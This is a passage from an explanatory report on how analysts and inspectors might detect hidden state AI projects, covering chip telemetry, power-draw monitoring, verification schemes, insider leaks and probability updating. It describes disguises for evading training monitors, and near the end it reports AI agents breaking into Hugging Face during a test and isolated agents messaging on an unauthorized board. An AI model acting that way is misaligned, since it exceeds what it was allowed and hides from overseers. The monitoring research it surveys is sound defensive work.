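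Companies often also keep secret who uses a building. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for particular sites are often confidential. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks this as "speculative", even though analysts have measured the site in enough detail to include the diameter of its fans.

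False statements are more informative than silence, but an analyst should ask whether they overstate or understate the project. Khazna exaggerated its progress at Ajman, as a company might do to impress investors and customers. A government with a secret cluster would be more likely to understate what it was building. Businesses also understate when it suits them. At one point xAI had 20 more turbines in Memphis than its permits allowed.

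## Judging what a known data center is used for

A state that hides an AI project inside a public data center does not have to hide the building, because outsiders already accept the chips, substation and cooling towers as parts of a cloud business. It only has to maintain a cover story for what some of the chips are doing, as the Soviet Union did for biological weapons work at Biopreparat's drug institutes.

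Civilian or commercial cover suits AI better than most technologies, because companies and governments buy very large numbers of the same chips for chatbots, science and training. A cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could use 100,000 of them for a secret model. That is a tenth of its capacity, and outside analysts' estimates of even Google's holdings are uncertain by more than that.

A 100-day run would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in lost rent. An analyst could look for the missing income in a listed company's accounts, but idle capacity, discounts or the company's own research might also explain it, and a state-owned firm may publish no useful accounts.

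### Who can see what

Outsiders have the least information. Satellite images and permits show a site's size and approximate power, and company statements may name the tenant, but a still image cannot capture the second-by-second changes in power that distinguish training from other work. Outsiders can also try to rent chips. A company that advertises 100,000 chips but turns every customer away is a little suspicious, though it may have sold out during a shortage.

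A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and whether the customer has linked them into one cluster. It can also measure how much data moves between the chips and read each chip's counters for temperature, power draw and memory use. Contracts and privacy rules usually keep it from reading the customer's data and programs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a customer controls only the software it runs, while whoever operates the hardware controls everything. The cloud company can therefore trust its own readings, but an inspector relying on them has to trust the company, which may be the party hiding the project.

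An inspector could see more than either, including records, sensor readings and staff, but only if an agreement allowed it. The inspection methods below therefore still exist only as proposals and laboratory tests.

### How training differs from inference

Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. During training, a developer runs many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. After every step, the copies share the corrections they have calculated, called gradients, so that they stay identical. During inference, the copies work separately on different requests.

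Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much data groups of chips must exchange when training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and when serving it to customers. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send and receive a total of about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving customers needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, less than 1/100,000 of that, because text takes up so little space.

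Sharing gradients also makes a training run's power use rise and fall regularly. Chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, and in a large run they all do this together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements, which show a drop of around 30%. Inference has bursts too, but requests arrive at random, so the chips' power use doesn't rise and fall in step.

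According to Rahman and Tajdari, training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because calculating the corrections to the model's weights takes about twice as many operations as running the model forward. A frontier training run also occupies the same chips for weeks or months, while customer demand for inference rises and falls with the time of day.

Reinforcement learning weakens most of these signs because it is mostly inference, and the developer updates the model only occasionally. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small fraction of the model, also needs little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits on communication would stop either kind of training.

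AI-run research is even harder to recognize. A secret laboratory's AI agents run inference, and their chips behave as they would if the agents worked for a bank. A classifier could correctly label this work "inference" and still miss the project. A "training" label may not reveal much either, since ordinary customers train and adapt models on rented chips every day. An analyst would also need to know the run's size and whom it was for, unless the site had promised to do no training at all.

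### Recognizing training from measurements

Several groups of researchers have tested how well software can tell these workloads apart, including when the operator disguises training as something else.

The easiest data to collect comes from counters already built into the chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They trained a classifier on labeled examples to distinguish training from other work. It was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a cloud company with 100,000 chips running only inference would see about 3,000 of them flagged at any moment, so it would have to look for chips that stayed flagged.

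The researchers then invented disguises and retrained the classifier over five rounds. It averaged 95.2% on types of disguise it had not seen, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It caught only 43% to 87% of runs that used the hardest of these. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips, which is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands.

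These results hold only if the operator cannot forge the counters, and no tamper-proof counters exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of use in how quickly a chip responds and how it uses memory, without requiring trusted firmware.

An inspector could avoid relying on the counters by attaching a sensor to the chip's power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this on a single H200, using 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The paper also tested four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time when it had not seen that disguise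 before. Adding a test for the brief drop in power when the chip updates the model raised detection to at least 98%. The operator's software cannot alter the sensor's readings, but someone has to install and guard a sensor on every chip.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The inspector records examples of the declared work, and software flags whatever looks different. On one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of declared inference, typically three seconds after the training began.

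The monitoring method raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except half an hour. Half an hour without a false alarm is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour per chip, which would be unmanageable with 10,000 chips. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake.

The example recordings are the greater weakness. If an operator trained a model while the inspector was recording "permitted" work, the software would later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control the recording and then test the monitor with training they run themselves.

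A single meter on the building's power supply would need much less access. Kimpson and colleagues searched simulated readings for the once-a-second rhythm of AI training and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Of the eight disguises they tested, only making the rhythm very irregular worked well. The strongest form of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but analyzing a full day of readings still detected 87% of these runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days of honest operation. In a small experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model.

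These figures are promising for such a simple instrument, but all the readings came from a simulation, because operators don't publish measurements of whole facilities. The researchers also had to invent the inference part of the simulation. In a real facility, inference jobs that run in regular batches could look like training. Batteries that smooth a site's demand for the grid could also flatten the rhythm of its power use, so the inspector would want a meter between the batteries and the chips.

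### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement could also make large training runs impractical by capping how fast groups of chips may exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version with two machines, each containing two A100s. Training sent one to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about ten kilobytes a second and generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a cap of one megabyte a second, which leaves very little room for a busier image service.

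They also tried DiLoCo, a training method that lets machines work separately and share results only occasionally. It cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes but still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected. Better methods of this kind might stay under a cap. The cap also doesn't prevent training inside one group of chips, so its value depends on how small the groups are.

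Honest operators would also exceed the cap whenever they loaded a model onto the chips, so the rule would need an exception for loading. The prototype's monitor ran on the operator's own machines, and its designers say it is trivially easy to falsify. A serious version would need hardware that the operator could not alter.

### Checking a declared cluster

Under an agreement, the operator could declare everything its cluster does, and inspectors could check the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the check into two questions, whether the declared work is what the operator says it is and whether it accounts for everything the chips did.

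The idea of re-running work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* In his scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would record the data, code and settings for each run. Inspectors would later pick some snapshots and repeat short stretches of training from the record to see whether they got the same result.

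Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the recorded computations. If an operator had falsified 10% of its records, a random sample of 50 would include at least one false record 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Inspectors have to repeat the computations on computers that both sides trust, because the records contain the developer's secrets. Researchers still need tests for data and code that an operator has designed to pass a partial check.

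Re-running can show that declared work took place, but not that nothing else did. Inspectors therefore also have to account for the cluster's total computing. They would add up the operations in the declared work, estimate the energy these should have taken, and compare it with a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work such a comparison could miss:

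largest hidden work = (uncertainty in energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Power readings alone give very little information about how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved. On A100s, 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, while hidden work in a lower-energy format could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, and the readings are consistent with hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because the chip runs the lower-energy format twice as fast. Two runs produced for the study used the same energy, although one did only the declared work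 and the other included hidden work equal to 41% of capacity.

Re-running the declared work on similar hardware reduces the limit from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the inspector knows how fast the operator's chips were running. No inspector can measure that speed reliably today, and without it the limit stays near 1. With further assumptions about what the hidden work looks like and how much power idle chips draw, the limit falls to 0.059.

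Even that would leave a lot of room for hidden work in a big cluster. If the same fraction held for 100,000 H100s over 100 days, it would come to about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4's training run. This overestimates what a cheater could do, since it assumes that hidden work runs at the chips' peak speed.

Inspectors could also monitor the data passing between a cluster and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data line that connects the two. The device would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would choose some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility,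 which would check whether it came from declared work. The device would copy the signal with passive optical splitters, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data center. They acknowledge that the device would not directly prevent the work. An operator could also carry the finished model out on a disk, so the scheme would need guards and searches at the doors.

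| Check | Access it needs | Tests by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Software on every chip, and hardware that stops the operator from forging readings | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together |
| Current sensor | A guarded sensor on every chip's power cable | One H200 |
| Building power meter | A guarded sensor on the power supply | Simulation |
| Caps on links | Control of the network between groups of chips | Four A100s, software only |
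| Re-running work and accounting for energy | The operator's records, power meters and computers both sides trust | Energy measurements on A100s |
| Recording traffic | A device on every data line out of the site | Design only |

### Checking the customers

A government can impose customer checks on its own cloud companies without a treaty. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. This reporting requirement came from an October 2023 order by President Biden, which also required developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked that order in January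 2025. The department's November 2026 rules on remote access use export controls to address rented chips.

A cloud company can check a direct customer's documents, payments and internet addresses. It sees much less when the tenant goes through a reseller, because the reseller is the contracted customer and may be the only one who knows the tenant's name. A front company with genuine registration papers would probably pass an identity check. The alleged front company in the Supermicro case had nowhere to put its servers, but a company that rents chips needs no space, so that clue would be missing.

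Technical records are harder to explain away than company paperwork. If an unknown trading firm rents 10,000 linked chips for three months, the cloud company should ask what they are for, even if the firm's paperwork is in order. A tenant could split its work among several cloud companies to keep each rental small. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that this can be detected if each company can classify the work on its own chips. The companies would also have to share their findings, which competitors in different countries have little reason to do.

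American checks would also miss a Chinese government project that ran in a Chinese cloud, and Beijing would be unlikely to expose the project through its own checks.

### Whether this could work against a state

Supporters of verification argue that, with investment, states could learn to check what a data center is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found a plausible answer to every obstacle it identified, and some of its proposed devices would fit existing data centers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their traffic recorder in a few months. Working prototypes of several checks within a few years is therefore a reasonable guess. Devices that rival intelligence services would trust could take much longer, and the 2025 study expects operators to be able to get around the technical checks until research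 makes substantial progress.

The opposing view is that these methods don't help where the state controls the operator, because the state writes the logs, employs the staff and can declare any room a military secret. Sensors outside the operator's control would partly solve this, since forged logs would not change their readings, but the state would still have to let foreigners install and guard them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as they can in nuclear matters.

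A refusal would be weaker evidence of AI use, however, because even an honest government could reasonably keep a rival's sensors away from its best laboratory's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used the same kinds of physical measurement to recover the design and even the weights of AI models.

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a tenant because it controls the hardware. But in late 2026, an outside analyst has no technical way to establish what a state-controlled data center computes, and has to rely on people who know what happens inside or wait for the model to appear. An agreement that allowed sensors inside would change this, but researchers would first need to measure the sensors' error rates on thousands of chips in a working data center whose operator was trying to cheat.

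## Following the researchers

Chips and buildings can show roughly how big a project is, but usually not what it is for. Some of the people who work on the project know its purpose, and they change jobs, attend conferences and talk to friends, so they leave traces even when they don't mean to.

### Who would have to know

The credit lists that companies publish with their models give a first estimate of how many people it takes to build one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the names on three of these lists.

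| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

Companies define "contributor" differently, so the differences between the rows mean little. The lists also probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centers, and the GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, which provided infrastructure for the training.

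Company headcounts are a worse guide. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and 770 later that year, according to The Information, a technology news site. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times story with unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Some of the new staff were to work in sales and product development, which a hidden project could mostly do without.

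The table below gives guesses about the staff behind a project with 100,000 H100s in a new building. Only the first row is based on published lists.

| Group | What their own task requires them to know | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The model's size, data and abilities | 100 to 700 |
| Officials and managers in charge | The purpose, and the fact that it is secret | 20 to 100 |
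| Buyers, accountants and lawyers | What the project buys, the price and the delivery address | 20 to 100 |
| Data center operators | The number of chips and their power draw | 100 to 300 |
| Builders and suppliers | Their own part of the site or order | Over 1,000 |

Compartmentalization hides less from the engineers on a frontier AI project than it did from the valve operators at Oak Ridge, because an engineer who keeps a training run going on 100,000 chips can see that it is a frontier model. But the engineer may not know who the model is for, or that the owner is hiding it. In a company that always keeps its next model quiet, most of the team could honestly believe they were working on an ordinary product. Fewer than a hundred people could therefore know there is something to hide, even if several hundred would have been credited on a public release.

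The number of people who know about a secret project also depends on whether the state hides the building or only its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists who would know about each kind of violation. A secret run inside a known data center involves the researchers, the officials, the staff who manage the cluster, and anyone who has to deceive the inspectors' equipment. A secret cluster also involves construction workers, suppliers, and the clerks who handle its purchases and contracts. An analyst who suspects a state is lying about what a known site is for therefore has fewer potential sources.

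### Traces of a career

Missing papers alerted the Soviet physicist Flyorov to the American bomb project, but they are harder to interpret in AI because companies now normally publish less. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the computing used to train it in 2020, then withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to share more, particularly about how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts can follow the trend. Until they do, outsiders can infer almost nothing from a company's silence.

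Researchers who stop publishing may have joined a hidden project, but people also stop for ordinary reasons. Suppose 2,000 people in a country regularly publish on large models, and 5% of them stop each year because they change jobs, fall ill or join a company that doesn't publish. An analyst would see 100 people stop in a normal year. A hidden project that recruits another 50 would raise the number to 150, but so would a hiring boom that lifts the ordinary rate to 7.5%. The evidence for a hidden project is stronger if 30 of those who stopped worked on training across many chips and came from the same two departments, or if several of them later turn up at an institute with no products and no publications.

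Some specialties are small enough for colleagues to notice when someone leaves. A project that had to defeat monitoring devices would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, counting graduate students, and another thought Europe had at least 200.

Job advertisements can show that a commercial laboratory suddenly wants engineers with security clearances. The laboratory has probably taken on government work, but this is not necessarily a sign of concealment, since American companies also sell openly to defense and intelligence agencies. Buyers are more exposed than researchers because they have to negotiate with the chip seller, the transformer factory and the power company, which keep the correspondence. They may not know what the site is for, so these contacts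 are more useful for locating a project than for explaining it.

### Travel limits and secrecy inside laboratories

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had restricted travel for years, and the report presented the extension to private firms as an escalation. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that officials were telling prominent AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

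The evidence for the 2026 rule is weaker than the number of headlines suggests, because Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and other outlets repeated its story. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the story. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, wrote that the aim was to protect trade secrets, which is plausible, since both companies release models that anyone can see.

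A travel limit shows that a government values what someone knows, but not that the person works on a hidden project. A limit on a university researcher with no known link to an AI company would be more suspicious. Travel limits also make scientists harder to reach as sources, because those who never leave the country have fewer chances to meet a foreign intelligence officer or to defect.

American laboratories have also tightened security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about new algorithms and moved some of its technology onto computers with no internet connection. RAND, an American research organization, explains that a company can lock a model's weights on a few secure servers, but its research insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A competitor can pick one up from a conversation or a glimpse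 of a screen. These are ordinary reasons for secrecy, so an analyst in Beijing who read about OpenAI's rules should not conclude that it had a secret government project.

### Insiders as sources

An employee who wants to report a secret project has little legal protection. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that Congress legislate whistleblower protections as part of rules on AI research, so advocates evidently think federal law falls short. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites reporting from 2024 that leading AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers.

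Even a strong whistleblower law would do little for an analyst abroad. It protects workers who report to their own government, which doesn't help when that government runs the project. Telling a rival state would normally be a crime.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that, under an international agreement, inspectors could meet employees regularly and in person, and show them what their employer has declared about their work. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length would not expose a whistleblower. The employer might send impostors, but inspectors could check the visitors against their publication records and ask questions that only a real engineer could answer. An impostor might also reveal the deception. The study considers such programs simple and ready to use, but doubts that they would be reliable against a small, loyal and closely watched group.

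Without an agreement, states have to recruit spies. Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, that human sources will become more valuable as AI spreads. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to recruit and handle foreign agents as a CIA case officer, thinks AI will make satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap for everyone, so an advantage over rivals will increasingly come from the little information that only people can supply, such as what leaders intend.

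He also expects AI-generated fakes to flood intercepted communications. If a state generated ten fake phone calls for every important real one, foreign eavesdroppers could not tell which were real, but an agent inside might know which calls had taken place. Intercepted calls gave the first lead on Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, and fakes like these might have hidden that lead.

Mulligan's article is about what intelligence officers should do and makes few claims about what they are doing now. As a former case officer, he may think well of the profession. Still, the purpose of a data center is the kind of fact that technical collection misses, so his argument applies better to hidden AI projects than to most targets.

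Mulligan says many potential sources feel conflicted about their own work, a motive that earlier weapons scientists shared but that may be unusually common in AI. Some would help the United States because they want it to beat China, while others care much more about the danger of AI and would want to hear that the Americans would develop it carefully. He also warns that a case officer without basic training in AI might hear something valuable about a project and fail to report it.

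### Why a true claim may not be believed

If an engineer announced that a secret laboratory had automated most of its research, the claim would sound much like what companies say publicly to impress investors. Readers would have no obvious way to tell whether it came from a frightened insider or an enthusiastic one.

Documents would help, but less than they once did. Mulligan notes that a language model can take real names, organization charts and an agent's past reports and produce a plausible stream of false intelligence. It can also supply fake photographs and papers, which once required an intelligence service's help. He reports that one AI system distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. If one in a hundred people who approach an intelligence service is genuine, a test that is 98% accurate for both liars and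 truth-tellers would pass about two liars for every honest source.

The most useful claims are those an analyst can check without trusting the source. The Iranian exiles named Natanz, which satellites could then photograph. An AI engineer could name a building, a delivery date or the company that supplied the electrical transformers. Claims about the model itself are harder to check, unless the source can smuggle out its answers to difficult problems that no public model can solve. Copying such material from a guarded project is very risky, so many honest sources will have no evidence beyond their own testimony.

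### A simple model of leaks

A short formula shows why the number of insiders matters so much. Suppose *n* people know the secret and each has the same chance *p* of disclosing it in any one year. The chance that all of them stay silent for *t* years is:

chance of secrecy = (1 − p)^(nt)

If each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *p* of leaking in any given year, a project stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. With 300 insiders, about as many people as are on the GPT-4 list, and a 0.1% chance each per year, the project has a 41% chance (0.999⁹⁰⁰) of staying secret for three years. Other assumptions give very different results for the same three years.

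| Insiders | 0.01% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 1% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 91% | 40% |
| 300 | 91% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 1,250 | 69% | 2% | Practically zero |

Nobody knows *p*, and even a project's own security officers can misjudge it, as the Manhattan Project's did. That project also shows how easy it is to overcount *n*. If all 125,000 workers at its peak counted as insiders, even the lowest rate in the table would make a year of secrecy almost impossible. Yet Germany and Japan apparently learned nothing of the project, because most workers had little to tell and careless talk at home rarely reached an enemy. The formula should count only people who understand enough to expose the project, and only disclosures that reach a rival. It should also keep counting people who leave, since they still know the secret.

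The bigger flaw is that the formula treats people as independent. Insiders share the same guards, the same pay and the same beliefs about whether the project is right. Suppose an analyst thinks a project is equally likely to be loyal, with a *p* of 0.01%, or unhappy, with a *p* of 1%. Putting the average, about 0.5%, into the formula for 300 people over three years gives a 1% chance that the project stays secret. The correct answer is about 46%, the average of the chances for a loyal project (91%) and an unhappy one (0.01%). An analyst who assumes independence will be much too confident that a large project has leaked.

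Conditions that affect all the staff can also change suddenly. An accident, or an order that many of them find immoral, could make everyone more likely to talk. Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, left for the United States only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Fewer people and more agents

AI agents already do part of the research at leading companies, by those companies' own measures. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude led. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher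 a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

These figures do not show how many researchers a project could do without, because writing code is only one part of research and a company can use agents to do more work with the same staff. But if agents let a secret laboratory cut its insiders from 300 to 30, its chance of staying secret for three years would rise from 41% to 91% in the middle column of the table. Agents also have security advantages over people, since they do not travel or meet journalists, and their operator can record everything they write and erase their memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that automation could weaken every method that relies on people. Mulligan agrees that intelligence from human sources is worth less overall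 when fewer people have access to secrets, though he thinks the remaining sources would still be valuable.

The project would still need leaders to decide what it is for and people to replace broken hardware, and cautious owners would want humans to watch the agents. If a state rented its agents from a foreign company, that company would have a record of the requests. Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude shows that providers do look for suspicious use. A state that ran its own agents would avoid this but would need more chips.

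Agents also leave more written records than human researchers, who can settle questions by talking. Thousands of agents coordinate through messages and files, which their owner usually keeps in order to supervise them. A single person who copied those logs would have far better proof than an engineer's recollections. Deleting the logs would make the agents harder to control, which might worry the owner as much as a leak.

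AI agents' behavior can also expose a secret project to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. If the agents had belonged to a secret project, the victim could have learned that an unknown and capable AI system existed before the system's owner knew anything was wrong. Cutting agents off from every outside network would reduce this risk, though OpenAI also thought its agents were contained.

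*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that developers could be required to train their AI engineering agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this training from its own agents, or never put it in. But according to the study, someone would have to remove it, and that person could also leak information.

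## Putting the evidence together

Analysts seldom get evidence as good as the photographs taken inside al-Kibar. They are more likely to have an unexplained building, a gap in the chip count and a few researchers who have stopped publishing, each of which may have an innocent explanation. Analysts can combine such signs by starting with a rough probability that a hidden project exists, called the prior, and revising it with each new piece of evidence. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

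### Updating a probability

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden project. Out of 1,000 countries in the same position, 50 would have one. A search that detects 80% of real projects would find 40 of the 50 and miss 10. If the search finds nothing, the country must be one of those 10 or one of the 950 without a project, so the chance of a project falls to 10 in 960, or about 1%.

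Now suppose the analyst has not made such a search but comes across a suspicious site, of a kind that would turn up in half of the countries with a project and 5% of those without one. Such a site is ten times as likely in a country with a project. Of the 1,000 countries, 25 with a project and about 48 without one would have a site like this, so the chance of a project rises to 25 in 73, or about 34%.

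The calculation is shorter with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a project ÷ chance of it if there is none)

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 19, which is 34% again. Even strong evidence can leave a project improbable, because far more countries have no project than have one. If the search finds nothing and the suspicious site also appears, the probability is about 10%, whichever happens first.

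| Prior | After the empty search | After the suspicious site |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 34% |
| 20% | 5% | 71% |

Two analysts who disagree about a site may therefore agree on the evidence from it but start from different priors. Nuclear history gives a rough starting point for the prior. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or about 4% of the nearly 190 such members. But that count covers half a century, and most of those countries could not build a frontier model. A state that has its own AI industry and is under export controls warrants a higher prior than the average treaty member.

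The ratio of ten is also easy to overstate, because analysts usually look at many sites and report the strangest. Suppose 1% of ordinary data centers look suspicious by chance. In a country with 250 of them, about the number that one study counted in China, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) that at least one will look suspicious. Even if a real project always looked suspicious, finding one such site would raise a prior of 5% to only about 5.4%. Analysts therefore need to judge how surprising a site is given everything else they searched.

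### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a hidden project only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed. The IAEA applies this rule. According to Baker, the IAEA does not report that a state has no undeclared nuclear facilities if the state has accepted only the basic inspection agreement, because that agreement gives inspectors very little power to look for them. Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit far more places. Even so, for 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force in 2021, the agency said its evaluation was still under way.

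A search that finds nothing also changes which kind of project is more likely. The satellite test described earlier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that a hidden project exists, split evenly between a large site and a group of small ones, and the search would find 90% of large sites but only 10% of small ones. If it finds nothing, the chance of a project falls to about 2.6%, and small sites account for nine-tenths of that. A second satellite search would add little, so the analyst would do better to spend the money on sales records or human sources.

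### Methods that fail together

Suppose an analyst has four methods, and each would find half of all hidden projects. If the methods are independent, meaning that a project missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the others, together they find 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). If they all miss the same projects, together they find only 50%. When all four find nothing, a 5% prior probability that a hidden project exists falls to 0.3% if the methods are independent, but only to 2.6% if they all miss the same projects.

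Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods, but their analysis gives reason to doubt that the obvious ones are independent. They find that satellite images and electricity records become less useful below about the same site size, and that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer other traces. A small site would therefore weaken three methods at once. Human sources and satellites look more independent for a large site, where an unhappy engineer might talk whether or not anyone had noticed the cooling towers. Mulligan expects a flood of AI-generated fakes, which could also corrupt several technical methods at once.

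Analysts can make the same mistake with evidence that a project exists. Five newspapers that repeat one anonymous report are one piece of evidence. Suppose each report is three times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. An analyst who treated the five as independent would multiply the odds by 243 instead of 3, raising a prior of 5% to 93% instead of 14%.

### How long earlier programs stayed hidden

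The earlier programs give some idea of how soon rivals notice. The table shows how many years after a program started a rival first suspected it, and then confidently identified it.

| Program and the rival looking for it | Size | Years to suspicion | Years to confidence | Deciding source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, Soviet Union | 125,000 workers at peak | Under 1 | About 1 | Spies |
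| Soviet bomb, United States | Perhaps 600,000 people | About 1 | 4, to the first test | Air samples |
| Biopreparat, Britain and United States | Nearly 50 institutes and plants, with other civilian bodies | 8 | 18 | Defector |
| Iran's centrifuges up to Natanz, IAEA | Plant for over 50,000 machines | 17 at most | 18 | Exile group's tip, then a visit |
| Al-Hakam, UN inspectors | One factory | 5 at most | 6 | Import records |
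| Al-Kibar, Israel and United States | One reactor | 3 | 6 | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow, United States and allies | Plant for 3,000 machines | Not public | About 3 | Not public |

The median time to confidence is six years, but it depends on the starting date used. Confidence about Natanz took under two years from the start of construction. The Soviet figure measures how long the Americans took to learn that the bomb worked, since they had known about the program for years. Germany never discovered the Manhattan Project, so whether a program stayed hidden depended on the rival as much as on the program.

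Size is a poor guide to how soon a program came to light. Biopreparat was one of the largest and took as long to discover as Iran's workshop research. Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programs during the Cold War and reported in Good Authority that assessments were less often correct for larger and more complex programs. Collecting more information about them did not seem to make up for the difficulty of understanding them. He also found assessments less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports, so foreign chip purchases may not give a project away, although imports did help expose al-Hakam.

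People supplied the deciding evidence or the lead to it in most rows of the table. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call human intelligence the surest way to find a secret store of nuclear weapons or material. They point out that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors.

### Programs that never reached the table

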